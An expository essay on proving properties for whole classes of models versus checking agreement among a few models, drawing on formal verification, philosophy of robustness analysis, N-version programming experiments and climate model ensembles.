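# Proving a property for a whole class of models and checking it in a few

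## Models, idealizations and the two strategies

The claim that an autopilot is stable, or that the climate will warm by a given amount, usually rests on a model, a simplified stand-in that people can calculate with when they cannot experiment freely on the real system. Because the model is simplified, a conclusion may hold in it but fail in the world. Researchers have two general strategies for dealing with this problem. One is to prove the conclusion for every model that satisfies some weaker set of assumptions, so that it no longer depends on the details of a single model. Control engineers do this, as do computer scientists who verify systems with random behaviour. The other is to build a few models with different simplifications and check whether they agree, as climate scientists do with their ensembles. Each strategy removes some simplifications and keeps others, and how much to trust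 the conclusion depends a good deal on those that remain.

### What a model leaves out

Philosophers call the part of the world that a model represents its target system. An idealization is a simplification in the model that modellers know or suspect to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* distinguishes two kinds. In Aristotelian idealization, modellers leave out whatever they think is irrelevant to the problem. A classical model of the solar system, for example, gives the position of each planet over time and disregards its other properties. In Galilean idealization, modellers distort a feature, for instance by treating the ice on a rink as frictionless when its friction is low but not zero. Some philosophers hold that leaving a feature out asserts nothing false, which is reasonable if the feature does not affect the result. If it does, the model wrongly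 implies that the feature has no effect.

Modellers can sometimes remove a distortion gradually, for example by adding a little friction at a time to a model of frictionless ice, and see how the result changes. If the system's behaviour approaches the ideal behaviour as friction shrinks to zero, a conclusion about frictionless ice is roughly true of real ice. But a nearly true assumption does not guarantee a nearly true conclusion, because some systems have a singular limit, where the ideal system behaves differently from the systems that approach it. Singular limits occur in the theory of phase transitions, such as boiling and freezing.

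Omissions from a model can be just as serious. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, signalled a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the system's designers had not foreseen. Officials discounted the threat, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that there is no reason to think a mathematical proof that the software was correct would have prevented the alarm.

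### What a proof about a model covers

A property, or specification, is a precise statement that someone wants to establish about a model, such as "the chance of harm is at most 0.22". Verification means establishing that the model has the property. Katoen, in *Introduction to Model Checking*, lists three verification techniques: deductive proof, model checking (in which an algorithm systematically goes through all the model's states) and testing. Proof and model checking cover every behaviour the model allows, whereas testing covers only those that somebody tried.

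Even complete coverage extends only to the cases in the model. On Smith's account, a proof of correctness relates a program to a specification, and programmers write both in terms of the same model of the world. The specification can be wrong. Suppose it requires a program to take a number C and return two numbers whose product is C. A program that always returns 1 and C can be proved correct, although a user who enters 14 wants 2 and 7. If the programmer then rules out 1 as an answer, −1 and −14 still qualify. The model can also be wrong, as it was at Thule. Simulation cannot reveal such an error, because a simulated attack is based on the same model and tests only whether the program agrees with it.

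Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, give these weak points separate names. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the property they wrote down, and the model gap is the difference between the model and the world. The evaluation gap arises when the checking procedure passes a program that breaks the property somewhere inside the model, often because no test reached that case. A sound proof closes only the evaluation gap. Proving the property against a formal specification of the world would still leave a model gap, because that specification is itself a model.

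Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions where both the requirement and the environment have firm bounds. For example, an 8-bit adder must return the sum of two inputs modulo 256. A model can include all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a proof can settle whether the arithmetic is correct. Heat tolerance is a separate property of the circuit and needs a different model.

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that program verification is impossible in principle, because a program sits in the memory of a physical machine and nothing proved about the program in the abstract can guarantee what the machine will do. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, rejects this conclusion. Fetzer was right that a proof can't provide this guarantee, but the same reasoning would condemn every stress calculation for a bridge, and engineers have good reason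 to keep making those. His argument does show that applying a theorem about a model to a machine requires an empirical premise connecting the two, and that people who rely on the theorem should state this premise and test it.

### The two strategies as formulas

Both strategies try to make that premise easier to believe. Write φ for the property and M ⊨ φ for "model M has the property φ". Let C be a model class, which engineers also call an uncertainty set: all the models that satisfy a stated set of assumptions, usually infinitely many. A class proof establishes that

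$$\text{for every } M \in C:\quad M \models \varphi.$$

Agreement among models, which philosophers call robustness analysis, establishes that

$$M_1 \models \varphi,\quad M_2 \models \varphi,\quad \ldots,\quad M_n \models \varphi.$$

In *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022) apply the class formula to systems that move between states at random. They leave some of the probabilities as unknown parameters, so one parametric model represents uncountably many ordinary ones. The parametric model satisfies a property over a region of parameter values exactly when every ordinary model in that region does.

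In *Robust!*, Houkes and Vaesen represent agreement among models as a list of implications: (M₁ & A) → H, (M₂ & A) → H, and so on. H is the shared result, and A is a set of data and auxiliary assumptions. Every derivation uses A, so their agreement does not test anything in it.

Checking a property in a few models differs in logic from proving it for the whole class. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) sets out the difference, using logicians' labels for "for all" and "there exists" statements. A single counterexample refutes a statement about all cases, but a finite list of successes proves it only if the list is known to be complete. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so checking every state it can reach would count as a proof, but nobody can do this for a real machine with billions of bits.

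A proof therefore has to cover all the cases without checking them one at a time. For programs, the usual method is to find an invariant, a condition that holds in every starting state, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out the harmful outcome. Each of these facts concerns only a single state or step, but together they show that no run, however long, reaches the harmful outcome.

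Neither formula mentions the real system. To reach a conclusion about the world, the class proof needs the membership assumption that C contains the real system, or a model that covers all its relevant behaviour. The conclusion then follows by logic alone. In Kang and Kim's version of this condition, a proof about a model bears on a deployed system only if the model can exhibit every behaviour the system can. This is an empirical claim, and no derivation inside the model can establish it.

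Occasionally a modeller has grounds to say that one of the n models is accurate without knowing which, and then agreement among them is enough. More often the modeller knows that all n are wrong somewhere. Agreement is then enough only if the real system belongs to a wider class that includes the n models, and what holds in those models also holds in the rest of the class. A class proof would have established the second premise. When no proof can be found, agreement may still count as evidence, though philosophers dispute how much.

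Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, use a well-known model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling to show why it matters whether the correct model is among those examined. Members of two groups move around a checkerboard according to who their neighbours are. In an extended version, each agent can see R squares away. Suppose that some result holds for every R from 1 up to the length of the board. Even though every value of R has been covered, we can conclude that the result holds of actual cities only if there is reason to think that one of these models is the correct model of a city.

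Support for membership in C has to come from measurements of the real system and from how the modellers defined the class. Houkes and Vaesen write that robustness analysis "cannot confirm its own constraints". They give the example of a set of weights joined by springs and sliding on a frictionless plane. A physicist can vary the stiffness of the springs indefinitely, and find agreement every time, without learning whether the frictionless plane was a credible assumption. A class proof has the same limitation because it takes C as given.

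### A valve with two signals

A small example shows how the two strategies can give different results. A valve opens on a first signal and closes on a second. The signals arrive independently, each with the same probability p. The exact value of p is unknown, but it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. (Real signals would have to be more reliable; these figures keep the arithmetic simple.) Harm occurs if the valve opens and does not close, so the first signal must arrive and the second must fail. The probability of harm is p(1 − p), and the permitted limit is 0.22.

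An analyst checking a few models might choose the two ends of the range, p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, because they differ the most. The chance of harm is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the first model and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in the second. Both models satisfy the property, so the valve looks safe.

For the class proof the analyst has to bound p(1 − p) over the whole range, and a little algebra does it:

$$p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{4} - \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

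The squared term is never negative, so the chance of harm peaks at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, which is over the limit. The class proof therefore fails, and the algebra identifies a model that breaks the limit. Every value of p between about 0.327 and 0.673 breaks it, which is about 87 percent of the range. The two models that agreed came from the small safe regions at either end.

The ends of the range are misleading because a higher p makes the valve more likely to open and also more likely to close again. Jansen and colleagues describe such trade-offs as typical of models in which one parameter governs several steps. If harm had meant only that the valve opened, its probability would have risen steadily with p, and a check at p = 0.7 would have been enough for the whole class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly warns that computer simulations explore only part of a model's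 parameter space and may miss important features in the rest.

The engineers could respond by measuring p more closely. If they narrowed it to between 0.30 and 0.32, the class proof would succeed, since the chance of harm would be at most 0.2176. But the proof would apply to the valve only if the measurement were right. If the real value were 0.4, the valve would be outside the class and its chance of harm would be 0.24, which is over the limit, even though the proof would still be valid.

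Measuring p more accurately would not test another assumption, that the two signals are independent. Both strategies rely on it when they multiply p by 1 − p. The two models that the analyst picked and the infinitely many models in the class all include this assumption, so it belongs to A in Houkes and Vaesen's notation. If both signals travel along one unreliable cable, they will tend to arrive or fail together, and harm will be rarer than the formula implies. If a power surge can send the opening signal and also disable the closing circuit, harm will be more common, and 0.25 is no longer the worst case. All the models also assume that both signals have the same p. An analyst can define a wider class that drops either assumption, but the bound on the chance of harm will then be higher.

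## What agreement among a few models supports

The two valve models agreed with each other, but most other models in their class contradicted them. Scientists still rely on agreement among small sets of models, and the best-known defence of the practice is *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), by the population biologist Richard Levins. Levins pointed out that even a flexible model contains artificial assumptions, so a biologist with only one model can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. A result that appears in all of them probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. Philosophers still dispute whether such models are independent and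 whether independence would be enough to justify trusting the shared result.

### When agreement guarantees the result

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, asked what a biologist must know for Levins's inference to be valid. If she knows that at least one of the models is true, the result they share must also be true, because it follows from the true model. If she knows that all of them are false, or doesn't know either way, the result may be false however many models share it. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, defends Levins but accepts that this argument is valid for arbitrary sets of models. He also points out that this is awkward because biologists turn to robustness analysis precisely when they know that all their models are idealized.

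A biologist could be sure of having a true model by including every possible one. But the longer the list of models, the less likely they are to have anything in common. The philosopher James Woodward has noted this difficulty, which Houkes and Vaesen describe as a trade-off between robustness and completeness. Agreement among all the possible models would amount to a class proof.

For agreement among the models to guarantee φ, at least one of them has to be right about φ, but it can be wrong about other things. Dethier (2022) observes in *The Unity of Robustness* that a Newtonian model of the solar system is strictly false but still gives accurate results within its domain.

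Agreement can still count for something when the list is incomplete. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, compares the modeller to a detective questioning people in a room that contains a single witness to a murder. Some invented numbers show how the comparison works. Suppose the room holds ten people, and the nine who saw nothing guess independently among five suspects, each of whom the detective thinks equally likely to be guilty. If k of the n people have answered and all have named the same suspect, the odds that this suspect is guilty rise by a factor of

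$$1 + \frac{5k}{n-k}.$$

In a room of ten people, ten identical answers settle the question of guilt, because one of them came from the witness. Nine identical answers raise the probability of guilt from 20 percent to 92 percent. In a room of 1,000 people, the same nine answers raise it only to 21 percent, because the detective has probably not questioned the witness yet.

Harris argues that adding models to an ensemble makes it more likely to include an adequate one, but that a modeller can't say how much more likely without some idea of what the possible models are and how well the ensemble samples them. Drawing models at random from a defined class supplies this information and supports a statistical bound. When the ensemble consists of models that research groups happened to build, nobody knows how many models are possible or whether any of them is adequate.

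### Agreement as evidence

Weisberg's defence of Levins makes a more limited claim, which he illustrates with the simplest model of predators and prey. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, then

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = abVP - mP,$$

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate of capture, and b the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. Both populations oscillate for ever. Averaged over time there are r/a predators and m/(ab) prey, so the ratio of predators to prey is rb/m. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, and each change reduces the ratio. Spraying therefore favours the prey, which is bad news for a farmer if the prey is the pest. Ecologists call this result the Volterra principle.

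The equations assume that prey could multiply without limit if there were no predators. If the habitat can support only K prey, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{rb}{m}\left(1 - \frac{m}{abK}\right),$$

which still falls when r falls or m rises. The principle also survives a third version, in which each predator can eat only so fast. The endless oscillation of the original model, by contrast, vanishes as soon as the limit K is introduced, however large K is. The comparison thus separates a result that depends on unlimited growth from one that does not. In the two models with simple formulas, the algebra covers every set of values at which both species survive, so the few-models step is only the move from one form of equation to another.

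Weisberg concludes that if predator numbers depend mostly on how fast the prey grow, and prey numbers on how fast the predators die, then, other things being equal, a pesticide will favour the prey. He says robustness analysis does not itself confirm claims. Confidence in this conditional claim comes from earlier evidence that equations of this kind can represent populations. Applying it to a particular field requires finding out whether the populations there are related in this way and whether anything else interferes.

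Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni made a stronger claim in 2010 about tractability assumptions, which modellers make only so that they can solve the mathematics. They argued that if a result follows from the same core assumptions under several independent sets of tractability assumptions, confidence in the link between the core assumptions and the result should rise. The idea is that it would be a remarkable coincidence if separate routes led to the same false conclusion.

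Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, contrasts agreement among models with agreement among bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all read 300 pounds, their owner should believe them, because a weight of 300 pounds would cause all the readings and so explain why they match. An ecosystem does not cause the solution of an equation in this way. So when several models with different false assumptions give the same result, the truth of that result would not explain why they agree. To explain the agreement, the modeller needs a further reason to think that the models capture the relevant part of the system.

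*Derivational Robustness and Independence* grants that the independence condition of 2010 is not credible, but maintains that each new derivation can still raise confidence a little. High confidence would require demonstrating the independence of every false assumption. Lehtinen (2018), in *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation*, explains where such an increase could come from. If models with the same core also yield other results that measurements confirm, those measurements support the core, and through it the shared result, provided that the core produces that result. Agreement under varied auxiliary assumptions is a reason to think that it does. On this account, the evidence consists of measurements already made, and agreement shows that they are relevant. Lehtinen allows that the resulting support may be rather weak.

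Schupbach (2018) argues that a new observation adds support for an explanation if it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier observations, even if it is not independent of them. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving erratically in water, and one explanation was that pollen moved because it was alive. Inorganic grains turned out to move in the same way, which ruled out that explanation and strengthened the support for Einstein's later one, that water molecules were colliding with the grains. A modeller who replaces an assumption and gets the same result likewise rules out the possibility that the result required the old assumption.

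Harris objects in the 2025 paper that this reasoning fails when models make incompatible assumptions about the same system, such as two different treatments of clouds. A modeller may think that at most one treatment can be adequate, except by luck, in which case the adequacy of both models cannot explain why they agree. Or she may think that the difference doesn't matter, in which case the second model was bound to agree and its agreement rules nothing out. Harris adds that a modeller who is unsure which of these holds is no better off. That last step is less convincing, because she does learn from matching results that this choice of treatment made no difference in these models, though not that the result is true of the climate.

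Dethier defends agreement with a theorem of probability. Let H be the hypothesis that the real system has φ, and let E₁ and E₂ be the findings that two models have it. Then

$$\frac{P(E_1 \,\&\, E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \,\&\, E_2 \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{S(E_1,E_2 \mid H)}{S(E_1,E_2 \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_2 \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

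The left side is the factor by which the two findings together multiply the odds on H. The last two fractions give the factor for each finding alone. S measures how much more often the findings occur together than they would if they were independent, in which case S equals 1. If the models tend to go wrong together, S given "not H" is large and the two findings together support H less.

The formula applies equally to evidence from models and from instruments, so Dethier concludes that philosophers should judge both in the same way. Critics reply that related models always share some idealizations. Dethier answers that experiments can also share a doubtful instrument, and that in both cases agreement can raise confidence, though not usually above one's confidence in the whole family of models or experiments. This seems right, and it shifts the dispute from whether agreement can ever confirm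 anything to how strongly the errors of particular models are correlated.

### How a shared flaw limits the support

The chance that five models are all wrong depends heavily on how correlated their errors are. Suppose each model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 cases.

Now suppose that a flaw common to all the models misleads every one of them in 5 percent of cases. Each model is still wrong 10 percent of the time overall, so in the remaining cases it errs independently with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The chance that all n models are wrong is

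$$0.05 + 0.95 \times (0.05/0.95)^n.$$

| Number of models | All wrong, independent errors | All wrong, shared flaw | Factor by which a unanimous answer multiplies the odds, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 5.26% | 16.2 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 5.01% | 16.1 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 5.00% | 14.5 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.00% | 11.1 |
| 50 | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | 5.00% | 1.3 |

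Adding a second model removes most of the error that extra models can remove, and the chance that all the models are wrong hardly changes after the third. With five models, that chance is about 5,000 times what it would be if the models were independent. Dethier's formula gives the same result for two models. Each finding alone multiplies the odds by 9, so two independent findings would multiply them by 81. The shared flaw makes the ratio of the S terms 0.2, which reduces the multiplier to 16.2.

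The last column of the table is less intuitive, because agreement among fifty models is weaker evidence than agreement among two. When the shared flaw is not at work, each of the fifty has about a 5 percent chance of erring, so at least one will usually disagree with the rest. If all fifty agree, then probably either none of them erred, by luck, or the shared flaw was at work, and on these figures the two are almost equally likely.

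Agreement among the models can't show how common a shared flaw is, because they agree whenever the flaw makes their answers wrong. Measuring that requires comparing their answers with correct ones.

### Twenty-seven programs written from one specification

Software engineers have been able to make that comparison. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system acts on the majority's output. The method should be highly reliable if the programs fail independently. The programs resemble an ensemble of models of nature in that different people attempt the same problem separately. Testers can check each program's answer against a trusted reference.

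For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar reflections, tests 15 conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and determines whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. To be accepted, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more random cases and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

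Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and on two of those inputs eight failed. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, calculates that if failures were independent, the expected number of inputs with shared failures would be 127, about a tenth of the observed number. The observed number was 100 standard deviations above the expected one.

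Programs from different universities failed on many of the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. Another Virginia program failed on only 71 inputs, but two of the California programs failed on all of those too, so a vote among the three could not have produced a correct answer on any of them.

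About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. More than one student, checking whether three points lie on a line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blame the difficulty of the problem rather than ambiguity in the specification. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

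The experiment was limited to one problem, short programs (327 to 1,004 lines) and mostly inexperienced programmers, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the common faults. Knight and Leveson conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations that assume independence predict, not that it is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They combined 23 language models, five agent systems and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of these 48, 27 made no errors in a million cases. The other 21 again failed together more often than independence predicts, on 429 inputs instead of 115. Changing the programming language did not prevent this. Among the pairs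 of programs in different languages for which a correlation could be calculated, 81 out of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a given circle. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much bigger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible trios and found that voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. Voting removed the errors peculiar to one program, but a trio whose members all contained the common mistake was no better than any one of them. The shared flaw in the calculation above sets a similar lower limit on errors.

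For systems that must almost never fail, even a careful experiment cannot establish that programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in ten billion runs, and testers would need tens of billions of runs to check this. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to treat it as an axiom.

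### Climate models and their relatives

Climate scientists have no reference program to check projections for the year 2100 against. They can compare their models with past climate, and they look for agreement within ensembles of models. The largest ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres around the world run their models under the same conditions. Its sixth phase, CMIP6, supplied simulations for the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

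Some of what the models share comes from limited computing power. The models divide the atmosphere into grid cells that are typically 50 to 100 kilometres wide, too coarse to contain individual clouds. Modellers therefore use a parameterization, a set of formulas that estimates the effect of clouds from average conditions in each cell. Harris explains in the 2025 paper that both the choice of formulas and the values in them are uncertain. Modelling centres choose different formulas and values, but all must approximate the same processes.

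Centres also borrow code from one another. In *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023) traced the ancestry of 167 models, concentrating on atmospheric code, and found 12 main families. Models in the same family often respond to greenhouse gases in similar ways. Counting every model equally therefore gives more weight to a family whose code many centres have adopted.

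Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, estimated how much separate information an ensemble contains by comparing the errors that 24 models made in simulating the climate of the twentieth century. The 24 were worth about eight independent models. Similarities extended beyond models from the same centre. It doesn't take much correlation to have this effect. In the standard formula for an average of n estimates whose errors have a typical correlation c, the effective number is

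$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c}.$$

A correlation of only 0.087 reduces 24 models to eight, and at that correlation no number of additional models could bring the total above 11.5. (Pennell and Reichler used other methods, so this is an illustration and not their calculation.)

The CMIP6 climate models showed that errors in an ensemble need not cancel. A model's climate sensitivity is the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles. Zelinka and colleagues (2020), in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, found values from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in 27 models, ten of them above 4.5 °C. In 2021 the IPCC also drew on past climates, observed warming and studies of individual processes, and judged that the true value is very likely between 2 and 5 °C, and likely between 2.5 and 4 °C. Several models were therefore probably too hot, and a plain average over the ensemble would have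 been too hot as well. The IPCC combined the simulations with this other evidence for its main projections of global temperature.

Another response is to weight the models. Brunner and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*, gave model i a weight proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-(D_i/\sigma_D)^2}}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-(S_{ij}/\sigma_S)^2}}.$$

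Here Dᵢ is model i's distance from observations, Sᵢⱼ is its distance from model j, and the analyst chooses the two σ values, which determine how quickly the effect of distance fades. The numerator lowers the weight of models that fit past climate badly, and the denominator lowers the weight of near-duplicates. If a centre submitted an exact copy of a model that resembled no other, each of the two would get half the original weight. For a scenario with very high emissions, weighting reduced the average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1 to 3.7 °C.

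These weights correct for duplicates and for poor fit to the past, but not for an error that all the models share. They also depend on measuring the right similarities. Harris notes that scientists now have many ways to measure how much climate models differ, most of which assume that greater difference justifies more confidence in a shared result. But two models that differ only in how they represent clouds may cover more of the uncertainty that matters than two that differ in many unimportant respects. As of 2025, Harris considers it an open question which differences to count.

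O'Reilly's *Modal Understanding of Robustness Analysis* (2021) recounts two opposing views of what climate ensembles can support. Wendy Parker set out conditions under which agreement would have special weight and concluded in 2011 that climate ensembles did not meet them. She argued that modellers could not show that an ensemble was likely to contain an adequate model, and that tests of past performance could make the models look better than they were if the test data relied on similar idealizations. Elisabeth Lloyd replied, in effect, that agreement among the models need not be the only evidence, because their common core, in which greenhouse gases warm the planet, has many kinds of support from outside the ensemble. Parker and Lloyd can both be right, since Lloyd's argument is strong for the claim that greenhouse gases cause warming but much weaker for a particular number of degrees, which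 depends on clouds and other processes that the models handle in uncertain and related ways.

### What a few models do well

A few models can differ in structure in ways that are hard to capture in a class simple enough to reason about. An epidemiologist can represent an outbreak with equations for the total numbers of infected and susceptible people, or with a simulation of thousands of individuals who meet and infect one another. A proof covering both would need a manageable class that contains them, and often no one can define one. Running both models is easy by comparison. If they agree, the epidemiologist has some reason to think that the result does not come from averaging over the population. A proof for a class that varied only the infection rate in the equations could not have provided this evidence.

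Disagreement among models is often more informative than agreement. If the one model that lacks φ differs from the others in a single assumption, the comparison shows which assumption the result depends on, as it did when the oscillation vanished in the predator-prey example. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni hold that the next step depends on the kind of assumption. A result may be an artefact if it disappears when modellers change something they assumed only for mathematical convenience. If it disappears when they restore a real influence they had left out, they have a new hypothesis to test about what matters in the world.

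Disagreements between models are easiest to trace to a cause when modellers change one thing at a time. The philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin points out that climate models usually differ in many ways at once, so a disagreement between two of them does not by itself identify a cause. Zelinka and colleagues had to separate the contributions of different processes within each model before they could attribute most of the increased sensitivity in CMIP6 to clouds, mainly low clouds outside the tropics. Other researchers then knew which observations to look for.

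The coding experiment of 2026 is a smaller example. Some programs differed from the reference because they tested an angle indirectly, using the angle that completes the full circle. The specification allowed either reading, and the two are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the rounding rule made them differ in borderline cases. Ron and colleagues thus found an ambiguity in a specification that engineers had been using for four decades.

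Some engineers have built systems that use disagreement between programs as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe the controls for the wing slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, where two separately written programs ran on different processors. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected and the crew followed backup procedures, without needing to know which program was wrong. Swedish State Railways used a similar arrangement that turned signals red when two programs disagreed. Neither arrangement could respond to a fault that made both programs give the same wrong output.

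## How a class of models is drawn and tested against data

Unlike agreement among a few models, a proof for a whole class also covers models that nobody has built, so its usefulness depends a good deal on how the class is drawn. Measurements can help to draw the class and can show that it is wrong, but they cannot show that it contains the real system.

### Four ways to draw a class

The simplest way to define a class of models is to give each uncertain number a range, as the engineers did for the valve. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways to define a class when the models describe an agent that chooses actions and chance determines what happens next. An analyst can put an interval around each probability. She can also start from an estimated distribution and include every distribution within a fixed distance of it, or list a finite number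 of complete models, such as one for each environment a robot might have to work in. If she knows that some of the numbers are related, such as one probability always being twice another, she can add this as a constraint, which makes the class smaller.

Ranges only allow for errors in numbers that appear in the model. To allow for unmodelled dynamics, which the equations omit, control engineers draw a bounded error around a nominal model. One common form is

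$$G(s) = G_0(s)\,\bigl(1 + W(s)\,\Delta(s)\bigr), \qquad \|\Delta\|_\infty \le 1.$$

G₀ describes how the nominal model responds to inputs of different frequencies, and W sets the largest relative error at each frequency. Δ can be any stable linear system whose gain never exceeds 1. (An engineer who knows which components the errors come from can give each its own Δ, which is structured uncertainty.)

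*dkpy* (Adams, Dahdah and Forbes, 2025) describes software that computes W from a collection of variants of the nominal system. Suppose that at one frequency the nominal gain is 2.0 and three test units have gains of 1.8, 2.1 and 2.3. The largest relative error is 15 percent, so W is 0.15 at that frequency and the class includes every gain from 1.7 to 2.3. The class therefore includes gains that no test unit had, such as 1.7, but a fourth unit with a gain of 2.4 would fall outside it. The paper demonstrates the method on 40 simulated aircraft actuators.

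The control engineers Smith and Doyle (1992) point out in *Model Validation* that a linear model whose only uncertainty is bounded noise added to its output cannot account for a loss of stability that the nominal model fails to predict. Suppose that in the nominal model a deviation shrinks by 10 percent at each step, and noise changes it by at most 0.1. A deviation that starts between −1 and 1 then stays in that range. If the real deviation instead grows by 5 percent at each step, it will eventually pass any limit. A class that varies only the noise contains no model that behaves like this, but a class that varies the growth rate can contain one.

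Nondeterminism is useful when nobody can justify any probabilities. The model lists what may happen next without specifying how likely each event is, and the proof has to hold for every possible sequence of events. A model of a road crossing might allow a pedestrian to wait, walk or run at any moment. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest treating the people around an AI system this way, because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. In the crossing example, the proof needs no estimate of how often pedestrians run, but it also cannot use the fact that they rarely run.

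Finally, the class can consist of all models consistent with recorded data. This requires an assumption about what happens between the data points. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) assumes a limit on how steeply an unknown function can rise or fall, and uses samples to compute upper and lower bounds on the function. For example, suppose the function equals 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, and its slope always stays between −3 and 3. At x = 0.5, the first sample allows values from −0.5 to 2.5 and the second allows values from 0.5 to 3.5, so the function must lie between 0.5 and 2.5. More samples would narrow the bounds, but no finite number can prove that the slope always stays between −3 and 3.

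Analysts can also start with several candidate models and discard those that conflict with new measurements. An algorithm in *Data-Driven Model Discrimination of Switched Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Inference* (2023) does this as data come in and returns the models that remain.

### Covering a system that is not in the class

The real system need not belong to the class if some model in the class covers all the system's relevant behaviour. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation. *Probabilistic Program Abstractions* (2017) applies this idea to software. If a simpler program allows every output the real program can produce, and allows no bad outputs, then the real program never produces a bad output.

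The two may describe the world in different terms, so the comparison needs an abstraction relation, which links each detailed state x to a set a(x) of abstract states that describe it. Let g(α) be the set of abstract states that the model allows after α. The abstraction is sound if, whenever the system can move from x to x′,

$$a(x') \subseteq \bigcup_{\alpha \in a(x)} g(\alpha).$$

The model must be able to get from some description of the old state to every description of the new one. Dalrymple and colleagues give a probabilistic version of this condition. Applying it repeatedly extends it to runs of any length. So the system never does harm if every harmful state has at least one description marked as harmful, and no run of the model from any description of the starting state reaches a description marked that way.

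A water tank is three metres deep. Its level changes by at most half a metre a minute, and a controller shuts the inlet for the next minute whenever it measures a level above two metres. An analyst replaces the exact level with four abstract states: low (up to 1 metre), middle (above 1 and up to 2), high (above 2 and up to 3) and overflowing. In this model, a low tank can be low or middle a minute later, a middle tank can be low, middle or high, and a high tank can only be middle or high, because the inlet is shut. No sequence of these moves leads to overflowing, so a tank that starts in one of the first three states never overflows.

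The proof applies to the tank even though the model has only four states and the tank has infinitely many levels. However, the model is somewhat conservative. In the model, the level can move from low to high in two minutes, while the real tank needs at least three because its level can rise from 1 metre to at most 2 in the first two. A proof that operators always have three minutes' warning would therefore fail in this model, although the claim is true. If a storm can raise the level by 1.2 metres in a minute, the abstraction is not sound and the proof does not apply.

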